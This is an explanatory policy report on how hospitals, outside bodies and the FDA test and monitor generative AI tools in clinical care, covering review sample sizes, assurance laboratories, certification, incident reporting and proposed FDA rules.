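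Retesting after an update costs a hospital much more for a tool that writes text than for a risk score. Rerunning a sepsis score on past patients takes little staff time, but a new version of a summary tool writes 3,000 new summaries that somebody has to read.

The calculation is also optimistic. A single serious error in 3,000 reviews would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630, and the hospital would need roughly 4,700 reviews with no further errors to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Reviewers also miss errors. If they caught serious ones only as often as doctors in the paediatric trial corrected wrong abbreviations (6 of 22), the hospital would need 11,000 clean reviews instead of 3,000. Paid reviewers who are looking for errors should do better than doctors finishing a shift, but the hospital would have to measure how much better.

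A large system can spare 250 hours for the test. Clinicians at Duke had spent about 490 hours on Scout's training course by early August. A small hospital that discharges ten patients a day would need 300 days just to produce 3,000 summaries, and by then the vendor might well have changed the model. Even a large system could not repeat the test for everything its staff do with a general model. Testing all 752 of Duke's saved prompts this way would take 188,000 hours, the work of about a hundred full-time clinicians for a year.

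The tests hospitals have published are far smaller. The next table gives the highest error rate that each test could have missed, at 95% confidence, if no output had contained an error.

| Test | Outputs | Highest rate a clean result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, prompt for up to 5 users | 5 patients | 45% |
| Keio, each task | 8 patients | 31% |
| McLeod, each vendor | 15 notes | 18% |
| Stanford, pre-visit summaries | 29 patients | 10% |
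| Duke, prompt for 6 to 20 users | 30 runs | 10% |
| Duke, manual check of Scout | 187 statements | 1.6% of statements |

These tests are still useful, since five patients are enough to expose a prompt that fails half the time. But a hospital cannot use them to claim that serious errors are rare.

A rate of one serious error per 1,000 summaries isn't especially strict either. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) counts 2,058,497 patient encounters at Stanford Health Care in the 2024 financial year. At that rate, one summary per encounter would mean about 40 serious errors a week.

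### What money does not fix

A hospital can pay for more reviewers, but it usually cannot buy access to the model's training data or weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Without the training data, it can't tell whether the model was trained on a public test set. It also needs the weights to keep a copy of the version it tested. The European hospital can keep a copy because it runs an open-weight model on its own machines and decides when to replace it, but it has to pay for the hardware and engineers.

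The most practical difficulty is that vendors update models without notice. Stanford can rerun its test cases because it chooses the models behind ChatEHR, but a hospital that rents a finished product may never learn of a change. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals and so has an interest in the problem, writes that many contracts do not require vendors to say when they have retrained a model. Vendors can also add AI to software the hospital already owns. In Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), health IT leaders say that a new AI product goes before a committee, but AI that a vendor switches on inside existing business software does not. The article adds that nearly every health system now checks tools at launch, but few can say who checks them 18 months later.

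Contracts can also stop a hospital from publishing its results. The hospital still learns whether the tool is safe enough for its own patients, but the next hospital has to spend another 250 hours answering the same question. If ten hospitals each reviewed 300 outputs of the same version and pooled the results, they would have the 3,000 reviews. A ban on publication prevents this, so it most harms the hospitals that can least afford their own tests.

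In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*, an executive at Cedars-Sinai, a large Los Angeles health system, says many AI companies lack robust tools for validating or monitoring performance on the hospital's data. Cedars-Sinai built its own tools, which few small hospitals could do.

Adding reviewers does not settle what counts as an error in free text. Two careful doctors can disagree about whether a summary should mention a ten-year-old operation, and a third opinion only produces a majority. Hospitals often avoid the problem by asking clinicians for an overall score, which hides rare failures. DIHI (2026), the Duke institute that built Scout, reports average scores above 4.75 out of 5 for AI-written discharge notes on patients' social needs. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.75 could still mean that about 6% of the graded notes received the lowest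 mark. A hospital learns more by counting only a short list of errors that everyone agrees are serious, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose.

### Ways to reduce the work

Hospitals can save most effectively by testing according to risk. For a tool whose errors are easy to notice and correct, a hospital could accept an error limit of 1 in 100. Testing to that limit takes 300 reviews with no errors, or 25 hours. The hospital could then spend more time testing summaries for patients who take blood thinners or have many allergies, where a mistake is most likely to cause harm.

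McLeod had enough staff time to do this. If each of its 25 evaluators spent five minutes on each of the 45 notes, the ranking took about 94 hours. Spending a quarter of that time checking 300 notes from the pilot against recordings would have shown whether serious errors affected more than 1 note in 100, although listening to whole visits would take longer than five minutes each. McLeod designed the evaluation to choose a product rather than to measure its errors, and that was probably a bigger obstacle than staff time.

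Models that grade other models' outputs could save even more time. Stanford's checker splits each summary into short passages, finds the most similar passages in the patient's record, and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether those passages support every clinical fact in the summary. Suppose such a checker catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries. To make up for the errors it misses, the hospital would run it on 3,750 summaries instead of 3,000. Clinicians would then read about 190 flagged summaries, which would take 16 hours instead of 250.

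The saving depends on the 80%, which the hospital has to measure itself. Clinicians would need roughly 250 summaries with known serious errors to measure it to within about five percentage points, and they would have to repeat the measurement if the grading model changed. The evidence on how well models grade clinical text is not very encouraging. MedHELM's jury may be less reliable than clinicians on visit notes, and the graders in *When Rubrics Fail* missed at least half of the inserted errors. Even when ChatEHR's developers used a model only to label what users had asked for, clinicians agreed with only about 70% to 74% of the labels.

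Comparing a summary with the record should catch invented statements better than a rubric does, because the grader can check the source. However, Stanford's method checks only statements in the summary, so it cannot find a missing allergy. Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* describes a study that also found gaps in completeness in AI-drafted replies to patients, although their tone and readability were good. To find omissions, a hospital could instead give the grader a list of each patient's allergies and current drugs to look for in the summary.

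Duke uses a model as a first screen for Scout and has a person confirm each finding before reporting it as fact. This is sensible, but the person sees only what the model has flagged, so clinicians should also read a random sample of the outputs the model passed. Automated grading is more reliable for spotting changes than for measuring absolute error rates. If Stanford's average rose from 2.3 to 4 unsupported statements after an update, with the same grader, something would probably have gone wrong even if neither number was accurate.

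Vendors could also supply test kits containing cases, marking rules and software that runs the product and scores the results. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes something close to this for Hyperscribe, a note-writing agent in Canvas Medical's record software. Twenty evaluators reviewed cases, wrote marking rules and checked scores, and logged their hours each week. The team released the anonymised cases, the scoring scripts and the agent's source code, so a hospital that uses Hyperscribe can start from a working test instead of designing one. With any kit, the vendor may choose cases its product handles well, so a hospital should add some of its own, including cases with local abbreviations and cases from its messiest records.

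Larger systems can share their methods, and Stanford has published its FURM templates. But only the simulation step comes as software, and the interviews and financial analyses still need people who know how to do them. Results are harder to share because ChatEHR and Scout are Stanford's and Duke's own products, so their error rates are weak evidence about the tool a rural hospital rents from its record vendor. A large system that uses the same product, prompt and model version could help that hospital much more by passing on its test cases and error counts. The smaller hospital could then spend its own 25 hours on 300 local summaries. Hospitals that can't get results from a system using the same tool could pay an outside laboratory for the shared part of the test, but they would still need staff who know the local records.

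## Testing by outside bodies and shared monitoring

An outside laboratory could spread the cost of testing over many hospitals. If it spent 250 clinician hours reviewing 3,000 summaries from one discharge tool and gave the results to 100 hospitals, each hospital's share of the clinicians' pay would be $300, compared with $30,000 if it did the review alone. The results would apply only to hospitals using the same product, prompt and model version, and the laboratory would have to repeat the work after each update. In 2023 a coalition of American health systems and technology companies proposed a national network of such laboratories, but it had given up the idea by 2025.

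### The plan for about 30 laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit with about 3,000 members. Its leaders proposed the network of assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*, CHAI worried that unequal testing standards and resources would lead to unequal access to good tools. The laboratories would be a "shared resource" that tested products against agreed standards. Unlike a European notified body, they would have had no legal power to keep a product off the market.

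Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that CHAI intended to publish report cards in a public registry. A small hospital could have read the results there without paying for a test. In October, CHAI (2024) released draft rules for certifying the laboratories, along with a "model card", a standard product summary that it likened to a nutrition label.

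CHAI had not settled who would pay. Vendors that pay for their own tests can shop around for a lenient laboratory, but the hospitals that most need outside help may be unable to afford it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes a meeting that same month at which about 80 people discussed who the main customers would be and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

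### Rivals as judges, and a hostile government

Duke Health's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* lists Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the planned testing sites. Duke and Stanford build their own AI tools, and Mayo runs a programme that helps outside companies do so. A start-up might therefore have had to submit its product to an institution that owned a competing one or had helped a competitor. This arrangement also raised questions about who would protect the start-up's intellectual property.

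The venture capital firm a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and Mayo had too much influence over CHAI and could use the laboratories to control which products reached the market. The firm has its own interest because it invests in start-ups, but the conflict it described was real, and disclosure would not have removed it. A testing fee would also be a heavier burden for a company with one product than for Microsoft. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms, which would have done little to reassure their competitors.

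Two federal health officials were non-voting members of the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) until July 2024. A month earlier, Republican lawmakers had warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to such groups. In October 2025, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* that O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

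The accusation had some basis. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the health department published an AI plan that cited the *JAMA* article and raised the possibility of federal rules to support private validation. But CHAI could not make anyone use its laboratories, and it had dropped them well before the October attack.

Anderson says the idea collapsed in early 2025 because hospitals were more worried about overseeing the tools they already had than about choosing new ones. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson has since called the laboratories a misstep. Yet Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) described them as a way to evaluate tools' continuing performance as well, so CHAI could have adapted the plan instead of abandoning it. In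 June 2025, Anderson was still telling members that the laboratories were "not dead".

### What replaced the laboratories

One partnership did start work along the original lines. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, runs vendors' heart failure algorithms in a secure environment on anonymised records from two medical schools, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* calls the data nationally representative, although the patients come from only two institutions. It adds that the partnership cannot validate algorithms locally for health systems.

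Good average performance across many sites may not help a particular hospital much. A central test could have shown that Epic's first sepsis model was mediocre overall, but not that it was barely better than guessing at one hospital.

Products built on general models would also be harder to test this way. A company that owns a heart failure algorithm can place it in BeeKeeperAI's environment, but one that rents a model from OpenAI cannot supply the model's weights. Either OpenAI would have to cooperate or the records would have to leave the environment.

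The American Heart Association is developing a rival laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate predictive AI for cardiovascular and related diseases. Fierce Healthcare considers it close to CHAI's original concept but smaller and better defined. The narrow scope makes the work feasible, because a laboratory can compare predictions with what later happened to the patients. The narrow scope also means that the laboratory will not help a hospital find out how often its AI scribe invents a diagnosis.

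CHAI now promotes partner companies that help hospitals manage and monitor their AI. One of them, Signal1, can produce a CHAI model card for a customer's tools. Monitoring at a hospital's own site can show local problems that a central laboratory would miss. But the reports go to the hospital that buys the service and do not automatically reach others, and a hospital that cannot afford a data scientist may not be able to afford Signal1 either. In February 2026, Signal1 said that CHAI had told its partners to stop calling themselves certified by CHAI, so buyers should not treat a place on CHAI's list as proof of quality.

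NIH, the federal medical research agency, also piloted an assurance laboratory with the nonprofit MITRE, but its purpose was to study assurance for AI used in research.

### The Joint Commission certifies hospitals, not tools

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals. Most hospitals use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's safety conditions, so its accreditation standards are close to compulsory. By contrast, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the commission's September 2025 AI guidance as non-binding. The guidance recommends that hospitals establish governance, protect privacy and data, tell people about their use of AI, assess risks and bias, and report safety events.

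The Joint Commission (2025) announced its partnership with CHAI in June 2025, aiming to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. According to HIT Consultant, it planned to offer voluntary certification to the more than 22,000 organisations it accredits or certifies. CHAI published governance playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched the certification in June.

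Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) lists five areas that the certification covers:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

The law firm adds that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore have a good committee and still use an AI scribe that often leaves out allergies. Certification should make it more likely that someone at the hospital is checking for such omissions.

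Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, was the first organisation to earn the certification. No other appears in news reports up to late August 2026, although Anderson said that many of CHAI's members were preparing to apply. Hackensack Meridian's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) presents the certification as a sign that it has the safeguards and monitoring to use AI safely. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Hackensack Meridian compares its tracing of every tool to a hospital survey, in which inspectors typically follow a patient's care from one department to the next.

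The process took three weeks, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, although Hackensack had already used its own governance framework for four years. In three weeks, reviewers can inspect policies, training records and monitoring reports, but they could not repeat the tests behind those reports across 18 hospitals.

The fee for Joint Commission certification depends on a hospital's type and size. Patients and other hospitals can learn that an organisation passed, but the certificate does not include its tools' error rates. 24x7 Magazine's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* notes that critical access hospitals may also apply. Many would first have to build the programme the certification is meant to recognise. Even Bryan Health, a Nebraska system whose five review groups each ask 12 questions about a proposed tool, was still defining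 its criteria for monitoring deployed tools when Joyce and colleagues described it in March 2026.

### A registry for radiology AI

A shared registry can detect some failures that a single hospital would mistake for bad luck. Suppose an AI tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans starts missing 20% of bleeds after an update, up from 10%. A hospital that sees 20 patients with bleeds a month would expect four misses instead of two, but the old version would also have missed four or more about one month in eight by chance. A registry covering fifty such hospitals would show about 200 misses a month instead of 100, far more than chance could explain.

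The American College of Radiology runs an early example of shared monitoring within its National Radiology Data Registry. Participating organisations automatically send outcome data from certain AI tools to the College, which reports each organisation's results back to it and looks for wider trends. Joyce and colleagues value the system's speed and the privacy it gives participants. But that privacy means a hospital outside the registry may not learn that a tool it uses is failing elsewhere.

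A fault at one site is hard to detect from pooled totals. If only one of the 50 hospitals had the problem, perhaps because of a new scanner, total misses would rise from 100 to about 102. The individual reports would be more useful in that case, but separating the fault from chance would still take several months of data.

Radiology suits this kind of monitoring because a radiologist usually reads the scan as well, so the registry can compare the model's reading with the radiologist's. A discharge summary has no independent second version to compare it with. Hospitals could still pool counts of missing allergies or wrong doses, but they would first have to agree on definitions and pay someone to check the records.

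### Networks for hospitals without data scientists

At a 2024 forum, Sonya Makhni, medical director of the Mayo Clinic Platform, said hospitals often told her they had no data scientist to tell them what to look for. She said helping them will sometimes fall to other health systems, but "sometimes and oftentimes" should fall to the developers (Fierce Healthcare, *Providers, vendors building health AI have 'shared responsibility' to ensure safe adoption*, 2024).

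Several networks offer help, including the Health AI Partnership, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network and Project ECHO, which began by having specialists in New Mexico coach rural clinicians by video and now has a programme on AI in medicine. Epic also runs user groups, although a vendor's own forum is an awkward place to compare its products' failures. These networks can teach a small hospital how to design a test or what to ask a vendor, but the hospital still has to find someone to run the test.

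Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also share parts of their inventories of AI tools. These often record the model version, known risks and monitoring practices, and each hospital could choose what to show to which partners. A small hospital could then find a larger one that runs the same version of a product and ask for its error counts. They expect this to need new platforms that work across organisations, and do not identify who would pay for them.

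The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which supports federal research on patient safety, would be a natural host for shared monitoring. On 7 October, AHRQ (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) for Healthcare Improvement Initiative", using the administration's term for AI. The announcement describes a prize competition to transform healthcare evidence and data, and a news item in ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* says the initiative has two parts. A prize might produce useful methods, but it would not track the errors of AI tools already in hospitals.

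### Why few people report harm from AI

Patients and their families are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong in their care, but most AI tools are invisible to them. A patient who has an allergic reaction a week after leaving hospital may know that the letter to the family doctor was wrong, but not that a model drafted it. The family doctor will probably see an ordinary clerical error, and the hospital may never hear about the reaction.

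Clinicians do not always know when AI has contributed to an error. Joyce and colleagues point out that staff vary in their awareness of the AI within a workflow, that updates can change a tool's risks, and that staff may blame something else for an error. Even clinicians who suspect the AI may not know whom to tell. Only 27% of clinicians in a Wolters Kluwer report, cited by Healthcare Dive, said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

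ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates medical technology, surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey does not measure how often AI tools fail, since it counted people rather than uses. Still, it is striking that 35% were unsure, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know.

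### What Duke-Margolis recommends

The white paper by Joyce and colleagues, from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and Duke's AI governance programme, recommends that hospitals use their existing safety-reporting systems to track problems with AI. The report form would include an AI flag, and someone who understands the tool would review every flagged event. The paper also recommends recording near misses, which are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. For smaller concerns, it suggests a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside the AI's output.

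Before deployment, the hospital would name an owner for each tool, set the error level at which it would pause the tool, and plan how staff would work without it. A separate team would oversee the people deploying the tool, and preferably the two groups would share no members. A large health system can do this, but a small hospital may have only one person who understands the software.

Duke already uses such a flag. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety investigation, together with the tool's clinical and technical owners. They record the cause, the severity and any harm that staff prevented. Dashboards then show trends for each tool and location. The design is sensible, but the paper does not report how many events this process has found, so other hospitals cannot yet judge how well it works.

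The flag also works only if the reporter suspects that AI was involved. A hospital with a complete inventory of its AI tools could instead have its software list, on every incident report, the tools that had processed that patient's record. The reviewer of a "prescribing error" would then see that a model had drafted the discharge letter, even if nobody on the ward had suspected AI.

The paper suggests that policymakers give legal protection to hospitals that share information about AI incidents, and create Medicare quality measures that reward good risk management. It also suggests that they clarify the rules for tools that hospitals build themselves and provide technical support to poorer health systems. The quality measures would need careful design, because rewarding low numbers of AI incidents would give hospitals a reason not to look for them.

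### Where a hospital can send a report

| Where the report goes | Tools covered | Who can report | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own safety system | Any | Mainly staff | The hospital |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Any AI tool used in patient care | Health professionals and organisations | ECRI and the reporter; others if ECRI issues a hazard report |
| FDA's device-event database | Legally, medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals, which must report some events; clinicians and patients, who may | The public, without patients' identities |

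The FDA's database, long known as MAUDE, contains reports of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths, with the reporter's account of what happened. Anyone can search it for similar events. A cluster of reports about one product is a useful warning, although a report does not prove that the device caused the harm.

The database cannot provide an error rate because it does not record how often hospitals use each device. Ten reports could mean ten failures in a thousand uses or in ten million, and many failures go unreported. The standard form identifies the device and its maker but has no dedicated field for the general model it runs on, so an investigator might not discover that two failing products use the same model. Mandatory reporting does not cover AI scribes and chart-summary tools that are not legally devices.

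In August 2026, ECRI expanded its reporting network, which dates from 1972, to explicitly cover suspected AI errors. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, share their findings with the person who sent it, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a safety risk. ECRI says that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients. Its own network can't measure these rates either, because it relies on voluntary reports.

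A hospital can still use an incident at another hospital to decide what to test. If it heard about the dosing errors in Duke's Scout, it could not assume that its own tool makes the same mistake, but it could check 20 similar prescriptions in an afternoon.

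## What hospitals, doctors and companies told the FDA in 2026

None of these outside bodies can make a company test its product. The FDA can if the product is a medical device, and on 18 August 2026 it published a 30-page discussion paper on how it might do so for generative AI. The FDA describes the paper, which includes 26 questions for the public, as a way to get early input. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy, and the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

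RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Such comments show what each group wants, and often what it has learned from building, buying or using AI tools, but they are much weaker evidence of which tests work.

Whatever the FDA decides will apply only to devices, so it probably won't cover most ambient scribes or summary tools like the one in Groningen. In September, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI.

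### How independently a tool acts, and how bad an error would be

The FDA would judge each function on two scales: how independently it acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the scale of independence:

- The tool gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart disease.
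- It directs an action, for example by strongly urging a patient to go to an emergency department.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts alone.

Two tools that act with equal independence can differ in risk because of the harm they could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Tools that only give advice can also rank as high-risk. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, the FDA ranks advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose as much riskier than advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy.

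The FDA would look at what an output leads people to do, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a tool's rank. A chatbot could also become more directive during a conversation. It might begin by explaining the causes of chest pain and end by telling the patient that care can wait until Monday. The agency is considering a higher rank for tools that patients use, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It would count errors toward too much care as well as too little, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

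Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each position on the two scales would require, or how the positions relate to the existing device classes. So a vendor can place its product on both scales and still not know how many cases to test.

### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way medicine examines and supervises doctors. Examiners cannot put every possible case to a doctor, and a vendor cannot try every possible input on a generative tool. The vendor would therefore test a set of competencies, using the finished product as hospitals would use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA proposes for these benchmarks:

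| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended use; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations and measurements; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency when the tester repeats or rephrases a case; performance across patient groups |
| Agents | Planning safely, noticing errors in other software and stopping for approval before irreversible actions |

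Each vendor would choose the elements that fit its product. Some of the elements address problems that hospitals have already had. For example, the calculation tests include doses based on weight and kidney function, and Duke's clinicians found that Scout added up doses wrongly. Repeating each case would address a gap in the Groningen evaluation, where researchers generated each summary only once.

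The vendor would also set its scoring rules and pass marks before testing. Human graders should be independent of both the vendor and the model developer, and the FDA would hold an AI grader to the same standard. OpenAI's own HealthBench scores would probably not meet that standard for a device built on an OpenAI model, because another OpenAI model grades the answers.

Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified outside bodies could maintain test data or carry out parts of the assessment. These bodies would resemble the assurance laboratories that two senior health officials attacked in October 2025. The officials objected to CHAI's influence and to public funding, so they might accept a laboratory that vendors paid for. However, it would have the conflict of interest that CHAI never resolved.

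"Clinical confirmation" would come after the benchmarks. The vendor could run the tool on past patients' data, hold a silent trial, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start. The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device.

Whether a tool passes could depend on whom it is compared with. The FDA suggests either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or the "median clinician in practice". In the London study of discharge summaries, the AI drafts did better than clinicians' own, but they might well have failed against a panel's consensus. The FDA has also asked how large these studies should be. Size matters just as much, because a silent trial that finds no serious errors in 300 cases cannot rule out a serious error in 1 case in 200.

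### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describes three ways the manufacturer could do this monitoring: rerun the benchmarks against the original pass marks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, though those systems would need testing too.

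Innolitics is strongly in favour. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but the argument has some merit. No study before sale would have predicted the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19, and none can cover a model update released a year later.

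The argument is much weaker for faults that a tool has from the start. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1 of every 200 outputs and produces 10,000 outputs in its first month. Clinicians who review a random 300 of them have a 78% chance of seeing at least one serious error, but by then the tool has made about 50. A test on 300 representative past cases before sale would have had the same chance of finding the fault without exposing any patients to it. So it would make sense to monitor for changes after release and still test before sale for errors the vendor could already look for.

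The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies collect real-world data without needing authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

But the FDA may not go much further. In April it told Harrison.ai that monitoring imaging AI could not replace testing before sale. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the ideas for monitoring.

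The exchange would also affect hospitals more than the FDA's description suggests, because a hospital that bought such a device would start with less evidence and have more work to do. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. Clinicians cannot review a sample of real outputs without the patients' records, which the hospital holds. Even if the manufacturer had the legal duty to monitor, the hospital would have to extract the records, and it might have to supply the reviewers.

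### When the model developer changes the model

A device can change without any action by its manufacturer when the model developer updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering controls that depend on the size of the change. The manufacturer might only have to record its assessment of a minor change in its own quality system, but might need the FDA's authorisation before making a major one. The manufacturer would rerun the benchmark tests on the changed device and compare the results with those from before sale.

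Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect when a cloud company changes a model without notice. Nightly testing is practical if the cases are fixed and software does the grading. It would still detect a change only after the new version had processed patients' data, so the manufacturer would also need a contract that guarantees advance notice. Hall Render doubts that predetermined change control plans will work well here, because the manufacturer must describe changes in advance and may not know what the developer intends.

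### The voluntary master file

A device master file is confidential information that one company submits to the FDA so that another company's application can refer to it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to an arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses it.

Suppose a vendor builds a triage device on one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could file information about the model and give the vendor permission to cite it. FDA reviewers would then read the file alongside the vendor's own evidence, and other vendors could cite the same file. Hall Render reports that the contents might include:

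- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- intended uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on health benchmarks, including for particular groups of patients
- safety filters, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show independently that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

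The file would solve part of the vendor's problem, because an FDA reviewer could learn about a weakness in the model that the vendor had no way to discover. But the vendor and the hospital would not necessarily see the file, so it might not help them design better tests. The EU's AI Act instead requires most model developers to give some information directly to the companies that build on their models.

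The scheme would also be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer might file to attract vendors who want an easier review, but health devices are a small part of the business for a company with more than a billion users. Innolitics suggests that developers could publish this kind of information in their model cards instead, which would help hospitals more because they could read it.

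### Hospitals and doctors want companies to do the work

Groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The argument is right about testing the product, but a company needs the hospital's help to learn about local abbreviations and whether tired staff check the drafts.

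The groups had made this point to the FDA a year earlier, when the agency asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. According to MedTech Dive's summary of those comments, hospitals and medical groups wanted monitoring but said that manufacturers should do it, and many noted that hospitals lack the resources.

In an October press release, *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The hospitals' association, the US Chamber of Commerce and the device maker Masimo have also asked for rules based on risk, but that leaves open who should run or pay for a test. Doctors have a particular interest in the answer because they sign the drafts, and the AMA has addressed their liability in a separate brief.

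The American Hospital Association (AHA) sent its recommendations on the day the comment period closed, according to *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Its reasoning is easiest to follow in its letter for the earlier consultation, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (1 December 2025).

In that letter, the AHA accepts the existing routes for clearing devices, under which manufacturers supply the evidence before sale. It wants the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds that trigger further evaluation and a duty to tell users how the tool is performing. It also wants the FDA's incident reports to record AI-specific problems, such as a mismatch between the training data and a tool's current patients. The letter suggests that the FDA could clear several uses of a device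 with fewer applications if the manufacturer provides a detailed monitoring plan. This is similar to the exchange in the FDA's discussion paper, which came out eight months later.

The AHA asks federal agencies to develop training, technical assistance and possibly grants, partly to support evaluation and monitoring. It says that some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff for this work, and that many of them have not deployed AI tools. It complains that vendors have often passed the FDA's application fees on to their customers. Vendors would presumably pass on the cost of monitoring too, but hospitals might still prefer that, because a vendor could divide the cost of one good test among all its customers.

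### Are the hospital association's two requests compatible?

The AHA writes that companies that sell AI tools "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity" of those tools. In the same letter, it asks the FDA to make clear that evaluation standards would not apply to clinical decision support or administrative tools. Those categories include many of the tools that reach hospitals without outside review.

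The association gives several reasons. Congress excluded some decision-support software from device law, provided a clinician can independently review its recommendations. Hospitals and vendors often build such tools for a particular problem and a limited time, perhaps six months, so new requirements could delay a tool until it was no longer needed. The AHA also wants scarce staff and money spent on riskier tools, such as those that diagnose disease.

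The legal reason is sound within its limits. The FDA cannot apply device standards to software that Congress has put outside its authority, and the AHA could consistently want contracts to make vendors responsible for that software. The argument about short-lived tools also reflects practical experience. If a hospital writes an alert suggesting alternatives to a drug that is in short supply for six months, a formal evaluation of the alert could take longer than the shortage.

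That example supports a narrower exemption than the AHA requested, for temporary alerts that a hospital writes for itself. But a commercial chart-summary tool may run for years in hundreds of hospitals. Exempting both would spare the hospital some paperwork, but it would also free the vendor from the standards that the AHA wants vendors to meet.

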